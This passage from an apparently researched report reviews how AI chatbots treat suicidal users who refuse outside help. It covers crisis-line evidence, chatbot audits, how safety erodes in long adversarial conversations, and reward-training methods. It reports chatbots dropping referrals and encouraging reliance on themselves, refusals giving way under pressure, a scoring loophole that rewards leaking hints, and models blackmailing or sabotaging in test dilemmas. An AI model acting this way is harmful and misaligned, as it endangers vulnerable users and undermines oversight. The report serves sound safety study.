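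An Australian trial shows how the choice of measure can affect the conclusion. In *Postcards from the EDge*, Gregory Carter and colleagues (2005) sent eight postcards over a year to patients a hospital had treated for self-poisoning. About the same share of each group poisoned themselves again, 15% of those who were sent postcards and 17% of those who weren't, but the postcard group had roughly half as many repeat episodes in total. The cards may have helped a small number of people who would otherwise have returned many times, or chance may have put more such people in the group without postcards.

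Trials with American soldiers and veterans were less encouraging. Comtois and colleagues (2019) sent caring text messages to suicidal soldiers and marines and found no clear effect on the main outcomes, though fewer people in the text group reported an attempt. Luxton and colleagues (2020) sent caring emails to military patients after psychiatric hospital stays and found no clear reduction in suicidal behaviour. Their trial recruited far fewer people than planned, so it could have missed a modest benefit. A letter from a hospital may also have meant more in the 1970s than an email does to someone who gets 50 a day.

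Crisis lines have tried something similar by calling people back. In an earlier study that Gould and colleagues cite, 80% of the callers interviewed said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many would have survived without the follow-up.

### Which practices have causal evidence

Two of these practices have support from randomised trials. ASIST training improved how callers seemed by the end of a call, although the trial doesn't show which counsellor behaviour was responsible. Brief letters and messages reduced suicide or repeat attempts in some trials but not others, and most trials had too few deaths to show whether the messages save lives.

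The evidence for empathy, shared problem-solving and safety plans in these call studies is correlational. A counsellor who ignored them would probably do worse, but they may have been easier to carry out with callers who were already improving. The finding that referrals weren't linked to outcomes is correlational too, so it doesn't justify leaving out the crisis number.

Professional consensus and ethical judgement support most of the remaining rules, including asking every caller about suicide, keeping active rescue as a last resort and limiting frequent callers. Trans Lifeline's policy of not sending help unless the caller asks for it rests on its experience and values, and no trial has compared this policy with that of 988. Such a trial would be very hard to justify, because it would randomly assign some callers to go without an ambulance. But a crisis line could ethically compare ending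 ordinary calls with a referral alone and ending them with a referral, a plan and a call the next day. This would test fairly directly whether staying in contact works better than handing the caller over to another service.

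## Does staying present create dependence or wear the refusal down?

A crisis counsellor who keeps a caller talking is usually trying to connect them to other help, such as a sister who can come over or a clinic that opens at nine. Critics of staying present doubt that an assistant will do the same. They fear that it will become the person's only support, and that a long conversation will give the person more chances to get what the assistant refused at the start. They also suspect that a company that profits from use has a commercial incentive to favour staying present.

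### When the person turns down outside help

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested how chatbots treat someone who wants to talk only to them. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, 150 with each. The scripted user began every conversation by disclosing suicidal thoughts, which ranged from a wish never to wake up to an intention to die that day. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". This continued until the chatbot replied without recommending help or the user had refused ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history, so the researchers could see whether the chatbot would bring up help again.

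All the chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. Nepal and colleagues counted how many refusals each chatbot received before it stopped recommending help, which they call persistence. Average persistence ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight chatbots stopped recommending help after one refusal at least half the time, but 27% of all conversations still contained a recommendation after the tenth refusal.

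Chatbots that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.80, where −1 would mean one was the exact reverse of the other. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave US and UK crisis numbers. After one refusal it wrote, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It still asked about the user's safety, but it no longer mentioned anyone else who could help. This is close to what critics of staying predict.

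The results for individual chatbots don't support either side as clearly. The table's first three columns give the share of replies after the first refusal, and the last gives the share of conversations.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Offered to continue | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
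| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 100% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash attempted essentially the same referral up to ten times, in different words each time, and almost never asked whether the person was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety every time but dropped the referral at once. It came back to outside help in three-quarters of conversations after the subject had changed, so its persistence score overstates how completely it gave up on the referral.

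GPT-5.6 Luna is the best evidence that a chatbot can stay with a user and also refer them to outside help. It nearly always did both, and also advised users to put dangerous items out of reach. However, its successor, GPT-6 Luna, urged outside help in only 78% of replies. Nepal and colleagues could compare two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and the newer version was less persistent in all five. Average persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs, while it was already low in the two Claude pairs. The researchers couldn't tell why persistence fell. Developers may have been trying to make their models less preachy, which would be reasonable in most conversations.

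Dropping the referral is less reasonable in these conversations. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude stop suggesting professional help to someone who only wants to vent, provided there are no signs of risk. Every scripted user had just disclosed suicidal thoughts, so how quickly Claude dropped the suggestion is hard to reconcile with that condition. The chatbots responded somewhat to how serious the danger was. They sustained 1.26 more refusals, on average, when the user expressed an intention to act rather than a passive wish to be dead. They also returned to the referral after the change of subject in 68% of the conversations about intent, compared with 40% of those about a passive wish.

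Only 173 of the 8,818 replies urging outside help (2.0%) asked what was stopping the person from getting it, which may be the most useful finding. If someone avoids help because they fear a visit from the police, an assistant won't learn that by repeating a crisis number or by dropping the subject.

The design probably made some chatbots look worse than they are. In the first two scripted refusals, the user said they wanted to talk to the chatbot, and the least persistent chatbots rarely received any others. "I'm here" is a natural answer to that. A user who wrote "I can't afford a therapist" might have got a different reply. The scripted replies also didn't depend on what the chatbot asked, so a good question about obstacles was followed by another stock refusal.

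The −0.80 figure for the link between low persistence and self-presentation is also less exact than it looks. Four of the 17 chatbots were versions of Claude, so they weren't really independent cases. A language model coded the replies, and when the researchers gave a sample to three other models, the share coded as presenting the chatbot as the user's support varied between 14.5% and 35%. Nepal and colleagues also tested the chatbots without the instructions and safety layers that companies may add to their apps. Most importantly, no person took part, so we don't know whether ten referrals would have led a real user to phone someone or to close the app.

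### Can an instruction prevent this?

In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a tighter comparison. They had a language model play teenagers in situations written by clinicians, and copied each conversation at the point where the chatbot suggested outside help. The teenager accepted in one copy and declined in the other. Everything before that point was identical, so the teenager's answer probably explains most of the difference afterwards.

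When the teenager declined help, the rate of failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points overall, and it rose for 17 of the 18 chatbots. Some of these chatbots record their reasoning before they reply. In a small share of cases, they noted the risk in this reasoning but postponed or skipped a step that the clinicians' criteria required, almost always because the teenager had said no. In one case, the chatbot reasoned that the user didn't want to tell anyone, "so chatbot won't push resources". These models seem to treat a refusal of help like any other instruction from a user. That is polite, but it lets the users who most want to be alone with the chatbot stop it from pointing them to other help.

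Mock and colleagues then repeated the conversations, but gave the chatbot the user's age range and instructed it to encourage support from trusted people, explain that it wasn't human and avoid emotional dependence. With this added instruction, declining help raised failures by only 1.6 points. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15% overall.

Much of the problem therefore seems to be a default that a developer can easily change. But many replies improved only from bad to mediocre. The share that partly met the standard rose from 42% to 67%, and fewer than one in five fully met it. The instruction also did not reduce failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk, which stayed at 52%. An assistant can learn to suggest talking to a relative too more easily than it can learn to notice that a person is in danger. As in the other audit, a language model scored the conversations,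 and no real teenagers took part.

### Do refusals weaken as the conversation continues?

The Raines' lawyers argued that long conversations weaken a chatbot's safeguards, and OpenAI had admitted that this can happen. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured the decline in three openly available models. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful request, for either specialised medical advice or information about building a weapon. A separate program classified every reply as safe or unsafe.

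The models' first replies were safe 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the request. By the eleventh message, counting the user's messages and the model's, the range was 38% to 61%. By message 101 it was 15% to 44%. Safety kept declining even while the simulated user's messages became milder. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions remain in the text the model works from and make further concessions more likely.

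The experiment shows that a good first refusal is poor evidence of how a model will respond to the fiftieth request. But its figures don't describe an ordinary distressed user, because the simulated user never tired, changed its mind or stopped to sleep. The models were also fairly small, and a single classifier made all the judgements.

A refusal may wear down within a few turns. *TAF-MED* (2026) reports on 4,000 short medical conversations in which the user announced a plan to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26% at the first turn to 63% at the second, then fell to 53% at the third. Of the conversations that began safely, 61% later turned unsafe, most of them at the next reply. Models ranged from 24% for Grok 4.3 to 96% for the worst.

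A person who keeps pushing after a refusal can apparently get a different answer quite quickly, which weakens the case for having the assistant keep talking. But a rule that closes a conversation after an hour would take effect much too late. To prevent this kind of failure, the assistant would have to close the thread immediately after refusing, and even then the person could open another one.

Failures also rose when simulated teenagers used emotional pressure after the chatbot set a limit, by 11.9 points on substance misuse and 9.7 points on medication advice. The added instruction cut these increases to 4.0 and 7.7 points. It helped much less with medication, which the person with the bad back is asking about, than with dependence.

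The strongest models seem more likely to keep behaving safely after they refuse. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tests models that carry out tasks with software tools, and finds that an initial refusal doesn't guarantee safe behaviour later. This problem was small for the strongest models and much larger for weaker ones. The tests didn't involve emotional conversations, though, and an agent working through a task faces different pressures from an assistant talking to someone who is crying.

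OpenAI's figures show uneven progress. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long self-harm conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. The next spring, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported a 50% improvement in safe responses when signs of suicide or self-harm emerged gradually over a long conversation, but didn't give the starting rate.

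OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on models released that August, states that 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with the self-harm rules in long simulated conversations, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI calls the drop statistically significant, but saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tested the new model with real users. The new score was still higher than the 83.9% an earlier version had scored a few months before.

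These scores are per message. A person who exchanges 60 messages with an assistant has 60 chances to get a bad one, so the share of conversations with at least one violation must be higher than the share of messages. OpenAI built the test from hard cases, and the rate in ordinary use is much lower. Even so, anyone who proposes that an assistant stay for months needs to know the rate per conversation or per person.

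One possible compromise is to limit the length of a thread without leaving the person. Salmani and Lewis's models were safest at the beginning of a conversation, so an assistant might do better if it periodically started a new one with a short note about the danger and what it had already refused. OpenAI already carries brief safety notes between chats. Tests of restarting long conversations are hard to find, and someone in the middle of a painful story might feel that the assistant was leaving them again.

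### Who benefits when the conversation continues?

OpenAI says its goal "isn't to hold people's attention". The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that the company has to balance safety against intense pressure to grow and to turn users into paying customers. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, all but the three most persistent chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82% of their replies after a refusal. It's impossible to tell from a reply's wording which motive is at work, because a good listener and a product designed to maximise use would both make that offer.

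A company could also unintentionally build an assistant that encourages attachment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, note that developers usually train models on what people prefer in single, short interactions. They found that a friendlier, more personal chatbot has its greatest advantage in those interactions. When they scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for such behaviour, the average rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

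In October 2025, OpenAI began publishing measurements of what it calls emotional reliance, where users may be attached exclusively to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment, or about 1.2 million people according to The Decoder. The estimate is rough because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

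In automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, 50% of replies from the August 2025 version of GPT-5 followed OpenAI's rules on reliance, compared with 97% from the October version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from the older GPT-4o, a clear but smaller improvement. Across the mental health tests, clinicians agreed with each other about what a good answer was only 71% to 77% of the time. In the long simulated conversations of August 2026, the score for emotional reliance was 96.1%, slightly below the previous model's 98.9%.

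All of these tests examine what the model writes. OpenAI's reliance test checks whether a reply violates the company's policies on unhealthy attachment. Every reply could pass this test even if the user received a hundred of them a day and saw nobody all week.

In a sample exchange from OpenAI, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT answers that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", then asks what makes these conversations feel easier. The question is good because the answer may reveal what the person finds hard about other people, but it also gives them a reason to write again. OpenAI would need to know whether the person later talked to anyone else to tell whether the question helped.

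### What months of talking do to people

In the most informative experiment on attachment, Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal workings of one language model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and personal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional subjects or politics.

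People found the warmer versions more engaging at first, but the advantage shrank from 11 points on a 100-point scale to four by the twentieth session. Attachment did not shrink with it, and users of the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Their emotional and social health was no better after the month. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency.

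Supporters of staying can reply that an assistant doesn't have to be charming to decline, ask what happened and help plan a call. It can do all of this in a fairly plain voice, and participants came to like the colder versions more over time. But talking about emotional matters instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points, while using a warm version instead of a cold one raised it by 2.7. A cooler tone would therefore remove only part of the risk, since someone who asks for help in a crisis is going to talk about their feelings.

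*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a 28-day experiment run with OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Among those randomly assigned to personal topics, the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Neither share changed much among people assigned to impersonal topics. Most participants still wanted to talk to humans, and the researchers recorded only stated preferences, not whom people confided in.

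People whose chat logs showed more validation of their feelings were more likely to prefer AI afterwards, but so were people whose logs showed more offers of support resources. Offering resources is unlikely to make someone dependent, so validation may not be responsible either. People who brought more problems to the chatbot probably received more of both.

Research on loneliness is more mixed. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) summarises other results from the same 28-day experiment, in which heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so people who were already lonely may have used it more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being.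 Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and the study did not assign people to use or avoid a companion.

Two randomised trials give less cause for alarm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people, in which chatting daily with an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, compared with playing word games. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that students given a purpose-built well-being app became less lonely over a semester, and faster than a control group. That app was designed to improve students' social lives, so the result doesn't show how a general assistant affects people who turn to it late at night.

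None of these researchers studied people whom an assistant had refused and then kept talking to. Their experiments support a narrower worry, that regular personal conversation with a chatbot makes some people want more of it without making them feel better. That risk applies mainly to people who come back every night, because one difficult evening is much less exposure than a month of daily chats.

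### Limits, reminders and better questions

Time limits are the simplest remedy. OpenAI already suggests breaks during very long sessions and encourages teenagers to take them. Published tests of these reminders are hard to find.

The closest experiment tested complete abstinence. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than 30 assistants. The two-week group's loneliness fell slightly more, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and they met more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment ended. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked an AI.

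This suggests that assistants displace some human contact even when people don't use them for company, since most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks. It is weaker support for a daily cap, because people who had spent more time with AI each day didn't benefit more from stopping, and all the participants were willing to stop for payment. A cap would also need an exception for danger, like the one that crisis lines make for frequent callers.

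An assistant could instead bring up outside help again later. Shi and colleagues suggest reminding people in emotional conversations to reach out to humans as well. Nepal and colleagues measured how often chatbots return to a referral, but not whether this led anyone to call. A reminder in every reply would probably annoy people, like the man who felt infantilised when a model told him to see a doctor.

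Asking what stands in the way seems more promising. It is central to gatekeeper training, which teaches laypeople such as teachers to recognise someone at risk of suicide and connect them to care. One well-known programme, Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR), teaches people to ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help, and refer them to it. The gatekeeper stays in the conversation to bring someone else into it, which critics say an assistant won't do.

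If the person with the bad back says they won't call the clinic, an assistant following this approach might ask, "Is it the wait, or how they treated you last time?" rather than repeat the number or promise to be there all night. If the doctor was dismissive, the assistant could help find another one, or draft a message the person can send without speaking to anybody.

Nepal and colleagues recommend adapting these principles, but they say nobody has tested which kind of continued engagement best helps people seek care. According to research they cite, programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes towards seeking it but have not, on average, changed behaviour, and people with the worst symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek it. The crisis line trial of ASIST is more encouraging, but its counsellors were human, and it didn't record whether callers later contacted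 the friends and relatives they had discussed.

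## How an assistant could be trained to decline and stay

An instruction can get chatbots to recommend friends and relatives more often. But a developer would probably have to train an assistant to notice indirect signs of danger or work out what keeps someone from calling a clinic, because these take judgement. A model will learn to stay with a person only if staying raises the score its replies get in training. Under rules that OpenAI researchers published in 2024, a reply's score went down if it asked the person a question.

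### Turning rules into a score

Developers first relied on people to rank replies, which sometimes taught models the wrong behaviour. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how annotators rating replies to self-harm requests favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline, although the number was no use to people elsewhere. The first model the researchers trained on human safety ratings also refused every harmless request in their test. The ratings had included too few cases in which refusing was the wrong reply.

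Their alternative, rule-based rewards, replaces most of the human ranking with simple checks on each reply. OpenAI developed it for GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a post on the company's website. It has four steps:

1. A written policy assigns each request one of three kinds of reply: an answer, a brief "hard refusal", or a gentler "soft refusal" for sensitive subjects such as self-harm.
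2. Researchers describe good and bad replies in statements that are either true or false, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's morals".
3. A second language model reads the reply and estimates the probability that each statement is true.
4. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the reply's ordinary score for helpfulness.

If *φ*₁ is the probability that the first statement is true and *w*₁ is its weight, the reward is

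total reward = helpfulness score + *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*φ*ₙ.

The researchers generated four replies to each prompt, ranging from ideal to unacceptable, and adjusted the weights until the better replies scored higher by a clear margin.

In an invented example, the rules give an empathetic apology a weight of +2, judgemental language −3 and a question to the user −1. For one reply to a distressed person, the second model estimates the probabilities of these features as 0.95, 0.02 and 0.9. The rules add 1.90 − 0.06 − 0.90 = 0.94 to the reward. Without the question they would add 1.84, so the assistant learns to leave questions out.

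The method enforced its rules well. In a blind comparison, the model trained on corrected human ratings never produced forbidden content, but it refused 15% of harmless requests. The model trained on rules refused 3% of them and avoided forbidden content 97% of the time. It scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety and willingness to answer harmless requests, while the other model scored 91.7. But the comparison included only harmless requests and ones that called for a hard refusal, so it doesn't show how well the model responded to people who mentioned self-harm.

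The rules left the model little room to keep the conversation going after it declined. A hard refusal had to contain only an apology and a statement that the model couldn't help. Advising the user to seek professional help or asking a question counted against the reply. The policy required a hard refusal when a user asked for help with wrongdoing. That would probably include buying opioids without a prescription, so the ideal reply to the person with the bad back was just an apology and a refusal.

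A soft refusal had to acknowledge the person's feelings and gently encourage them to get help, but asking questions still counted against it. The researchers' ideal reply to someone who asks how to kill themselves tells the person that they are not alone and mentions mental health professionals. It ends with "Unfortunately, I cannot help with that request," which leaves the person with nothing to respond to.

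Mu and colleagues used a simplified policy for the experiment, not OpenAI's real one. A developer could reward questions instead. Refusals have already changed in other ways. Li and colleagues found that models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to 0–4%.

Rules are harder to write for subtle qualities. The largest grading model could detect with 98% accuracy whether an apology acknowledged the user's feelings, but judging whether the apology suits what the person has just written is much more difficult.

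### Rewarding the most helpful safe reply

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) presents the training method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. Earlier models learned to judge the request and then either answer in full or refuse, which made them sensitive to phrasing. For example, OpenAI's o3 model gave exact figures when a user asked for the battery and wiring needed to set off a firework charge from a distance, but replied only that it couldn't help when the user asked for the same figures a little more bluntly.

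Safe-completion judges the reply instead. In the first stage, supervised training, the researchers give a reasoning model each request together with the relevant safety policy, and tell it to consult the policy before replying in one of three ways:

- If the request is harmless, it answers directly.
- If the subject is restricted but not forbidden, it gives general guidance without details that someone could act on.
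- If even general guidance would be unsafe, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

Another model filters out unsafe replies. The researchers then remove the policy from the prompt and train the model to produce the same reasoning and reply without it.

In the second stage, the model writes its own replies and learns from their scores. Each reply gets a score from 0 to 1 for safety, *s*, and another for helpfulness, *h*. The reward is

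*r* = *h* × *s*.

A reply receives no reward if its safety score is 0, and almost none if it is useless. Helpfulness includes both direct help with the task and indirect help, which means supporting the person's well-being and goals through safe alternatives and a well-explained refusal. This scoring rewards the model for refusing well, and it may partly correct the tendency of some reward models to undervalue partial answers.

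Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion with refusal training in two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair differed only in their safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, were products that also differed in many other ways. Outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared replies to 2,000 real prompts about illegal activity.

| Model | Replies rated safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
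|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion) | 90% | 56% |

The researchers also had a model grade replies to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. In the controlled pair, safe-completion helped most with malicious requests, where safe replies gained more than a point for helpfulness on a four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. Its mistakes were also milder. Of its unsafe replies about dangerous biology, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. But in the controlled pair, safe-completion was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think the extra failures were probably minor.

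These figures provide little evidence about people in distress. Yuan and colleagues break their results down into illegal activity, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, with no category for suicide or self-harm. They also scored a safe reply 2 out of 4 if it gave general well-being guidance, and 3 if it gave a partial answer or a concrete alternative. A reply that only listened and asked questions would probably have scored 2 at best, because this test rewarded useful information more than attention.

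The policy has an exception for people who clearly intend harm. If a user writes "I want to blow up this building", the model should "disengage" and politely refuse, even if they ask only for general information that would otherwise be allowed. Yuan and colleagues don't describe closing the thread, and a model can refuse without ending the conversation. But the exception requires less of the model than OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, whose preferred reply to someone who wants to shoot a person suggests that they talk to somebody they trust. A model that interprets "harm" broadly could also disengage from someone who says they plan to buy pills illegally.

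### The reward for refusing to find a painkiller seller

These invented scores illustrate how the formula might rate three replies to the person who asks where to buy opioids without a prescription.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, with sellers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |

Under safe-completion training, a full answer scores almost the same as a bare refusal, because the full answer is dangerous and the bare refusal is useless. A refusal that offers alternatives scores six times as high as a bare one. The older training rewarded the correct decision to refuse, so a bare refusal could score as high as one with alternatives.

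The formula can also give a reply a higher score for leaking harmful information. Suppose the model adds a hint about the kind of website where people sell pills, and this raises helpfulness from 0.6 to 0.8. The reply then outscores the clean refusal, which gets 0.60, whenever its safety score stays above 0.75, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. If the grader treats the hint as a small lapse and gives it 0.9 for safety, the reply earns 0.72. A stricter grader would prevent this, but it might also take points off a useful warning that street pills can contain fentanyl.

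The reward also doesn't measure what happens next. The model earns 0.60 for the third reply whether the person rings the clinic in the morning or closes the app and buys counterfeit pills. The developer therefore can't use this score to learn which refusals help people.

For the same reason, the formula may not distinguish referring the user elsewhere from staying to help. "Speak to your doctor or a pharmacist" is a safe alternative, and so is an offer to work out what to tell the clinic. A grader might score the offer higher, but that score would be a guess about which reply leads the user to make the phone call.

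### Training on whole conversations

To reward an assistant for staying, a developer would have to score what follows the refusal. Training by trial and error on people in crisis would be wrong, so the obvious substitute is a simulated user. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a general method of this kind. The assistant has several complete conversations about the same task with a simulated user, and learns from how well each turned out compared with the others. The researchers also turn the simulated user's private thoughts and reactions into notes on particular replies, and use these notes to guide the assistant during training.

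*MIMESIS* is not about refusals, and published work on training an assistant to decline and stay in this way is hard to find. The rest of this design is therefore a proposal that combines existing methods.

Each simulated user would have an opening request and a hidden situation. The user with the bad back might know that the pills run out on Friday and that the clinic's receptionist was rude last time, but would mention the receptionist only if the assistant asked what was stopping them from calling the clinic. Some simulated users should argue or invent a cover story. Others should accept the refusal and leave, because the assistant also has to learn when to let a user leave.

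These simulated users are hard to make realistic. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) warns that a simulator with two goals can easily satisfy one by neglecting the other, for example by unnaturally putting all its information in the first message. An assistant trained with such a user would never have to ask about the receptionist.

The assistant would need one score for safety, meaning that it keeps to its refusal, and another for attending to the person. Suppose it makes five replies and names a seller in the fourth, so its safety scores are 1, 1, 1, 0.2 and 1. If it gets 0.8 for attention and the developer multiplies that by the average safety score, the conversation scores 0.84 × 0.8 = 0.67. A conversation in which the assistant never names a seller but gets only 0.5 for attention scores 0.50, so training would favour the assistant that named the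 seller. If the developer uses the lowest safety score instead of the average, the first conversation scores only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the second still scores 0.50.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) applies a similar principle to testing. A judging model reads conversations in which a simulated user sends 20 messages, and marks whether the chatbot recognised the danger each time. To earn the top rating, the chatbot must fully recognise the danger in at least 60% of the risky messages and must not miss any message about planning or attempting suicide.

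The attention score should reward the assistant for finding out what the person needs and offering something that fits. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots rarely ask what is stopping someone from getting help. The length of the conversation shouldn't count, so if the person leaves after four messages to ring the clinic, the assistant should get full marks.

Clinicians could define a good conversation. For *DistressBench* (2026), clinicians wrote scoring guides for 718 simulated exchanges about suicide and self-harm, which is close to what this training would need. But the paper also reports a negative result on the reliability of clinical safety labels for individual turns, and a model trained directly on such labels would learn some of their errors. It would probably be better to have several clinicians rate whole conversations, then use their ratings to check an automatic grader.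 *DistressBench* rankings also change when reply length is taken into account. Nearly all the benchmark's longer exchanges contain just three user messages, so it can't show what happens when someone returns every night.

Even in a good simulation, a simulated person can agree to call the clinic when there is no clinic and they are in no pain. An assistant could therefore become very good at getting simulated people to agree without making a real person any more likely to call.

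### Changing a model without retraining it

Prompting takes much less work than these methods. *PsychoSafe* (2026) presents a prompt that draws on how professionals handle crises. It raised the overall quality of refusals by 28.1% over a generic prompt and didn't harm performance on other tasks. However, the researchers measured quality with psychological criteria similar in spirit to the prompt, so the result shows that models can follow such advice but doesn't show whether the people they refuse are better off.

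A developer can also change a model's internal activity while it writes, a technique called activation steering. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) used it in *ALTSTEER* to turn bare refusals into refusals with an explanation or alternative. They recorded the model's activity, a long list of numbers, for harmful requests it refused and harmful requests it answered. They subtracted one average from the other to get a direction associated with refusing. They then found a second direction by comparing short refusals with explained ones, and removed the part of it that overlapped with the first.

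If *h* is the model's activity, *u* the refusing direction and *v* the direction towards alternatives, the steered activity at word *i* is roughly

*h*′ = *h* + *a*(1 − √(*i*/*T*))*u* + *b*(1 + √(*i*/*T*))*v*.

Here *a* and *b* set the starting strengths, and *T* is the maximum length of the reply. The push towards refusing is strongest at the first word and falls to zero by *T*, while the push towards alternatives doubles. The steering switches on only when the model's activity already leans towards refusing, so it has little effect on ordinary requests.

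Steering raised the share of harmful requests for which Llama-3.1, a small open model, offered a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%. But the share of alternatives that contained harmful information also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because the model also offered many more alternatives, the number of unsafe ones rose from about 2 per 100 requests to about 13. Steering hardly helped Qwen2.5, which offered safe alternatives for 84.3% of the requests before steering and 83.1% after.

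These experiments also give a technical reason to refuse first. When Kwon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1 only towards alternatives, 24.9% of its alternatives leaked harmful information. When they steered it towards both refusal and alternatives but reversed the order, the share of replies that did both fell from 96% to 79% on one set of requests and from 80% to 72% on another. These results don't show which order people prefer, because they only measure what the model writes.

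In a simpler approach, a program detected bare refusals and asked the model to rewrite them with a safe suggestion. This matched or beat steering on all four sets of requests, but used 1.6 model calls per request instead of one.

Neither approach has much to do with attention to the user. Kwon and colleagues found their second direction using explained refusals that gave a reason and one safe alternative but didn't ask the user anything. Their only test of longer conversations used two turns and checked whether the steering would switch on. It didn't check whether the refusal would hold if the user argued.

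### Teaching the reasons as well as the reply

A model can learn what a good refusal looks like without learning when it is appropriate. If a developer trains it on 10,000 refusals that each end with a question about the person's situation, it might learn to find out what people need, or it might just learn to end every refusal with a question. Anthropic has proposed "model spec midtraining" to address this. Before showing the model examples of good behaviour, the developer trains it on documents that discuss the intended behaviour and the reasons for it.

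Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that training examples can reduce misconduct much more when they include ethical reasoning. They put older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed good ethical reasoning, misconduct fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

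The researchers got the same result with 28 times less text by switching to conversations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule, and the assistant gave them thoughtful advice. The person with the bad back is in much the same position, since they want pain relief and are considering an illegal way to get it. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, misconduct was 19%.

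Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on about 12,000 stories about an AI with good psychological skills, such as setting healthy boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although many of the stories were about ordinary conversations with users. They don't know whether these skills caused the reduction or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

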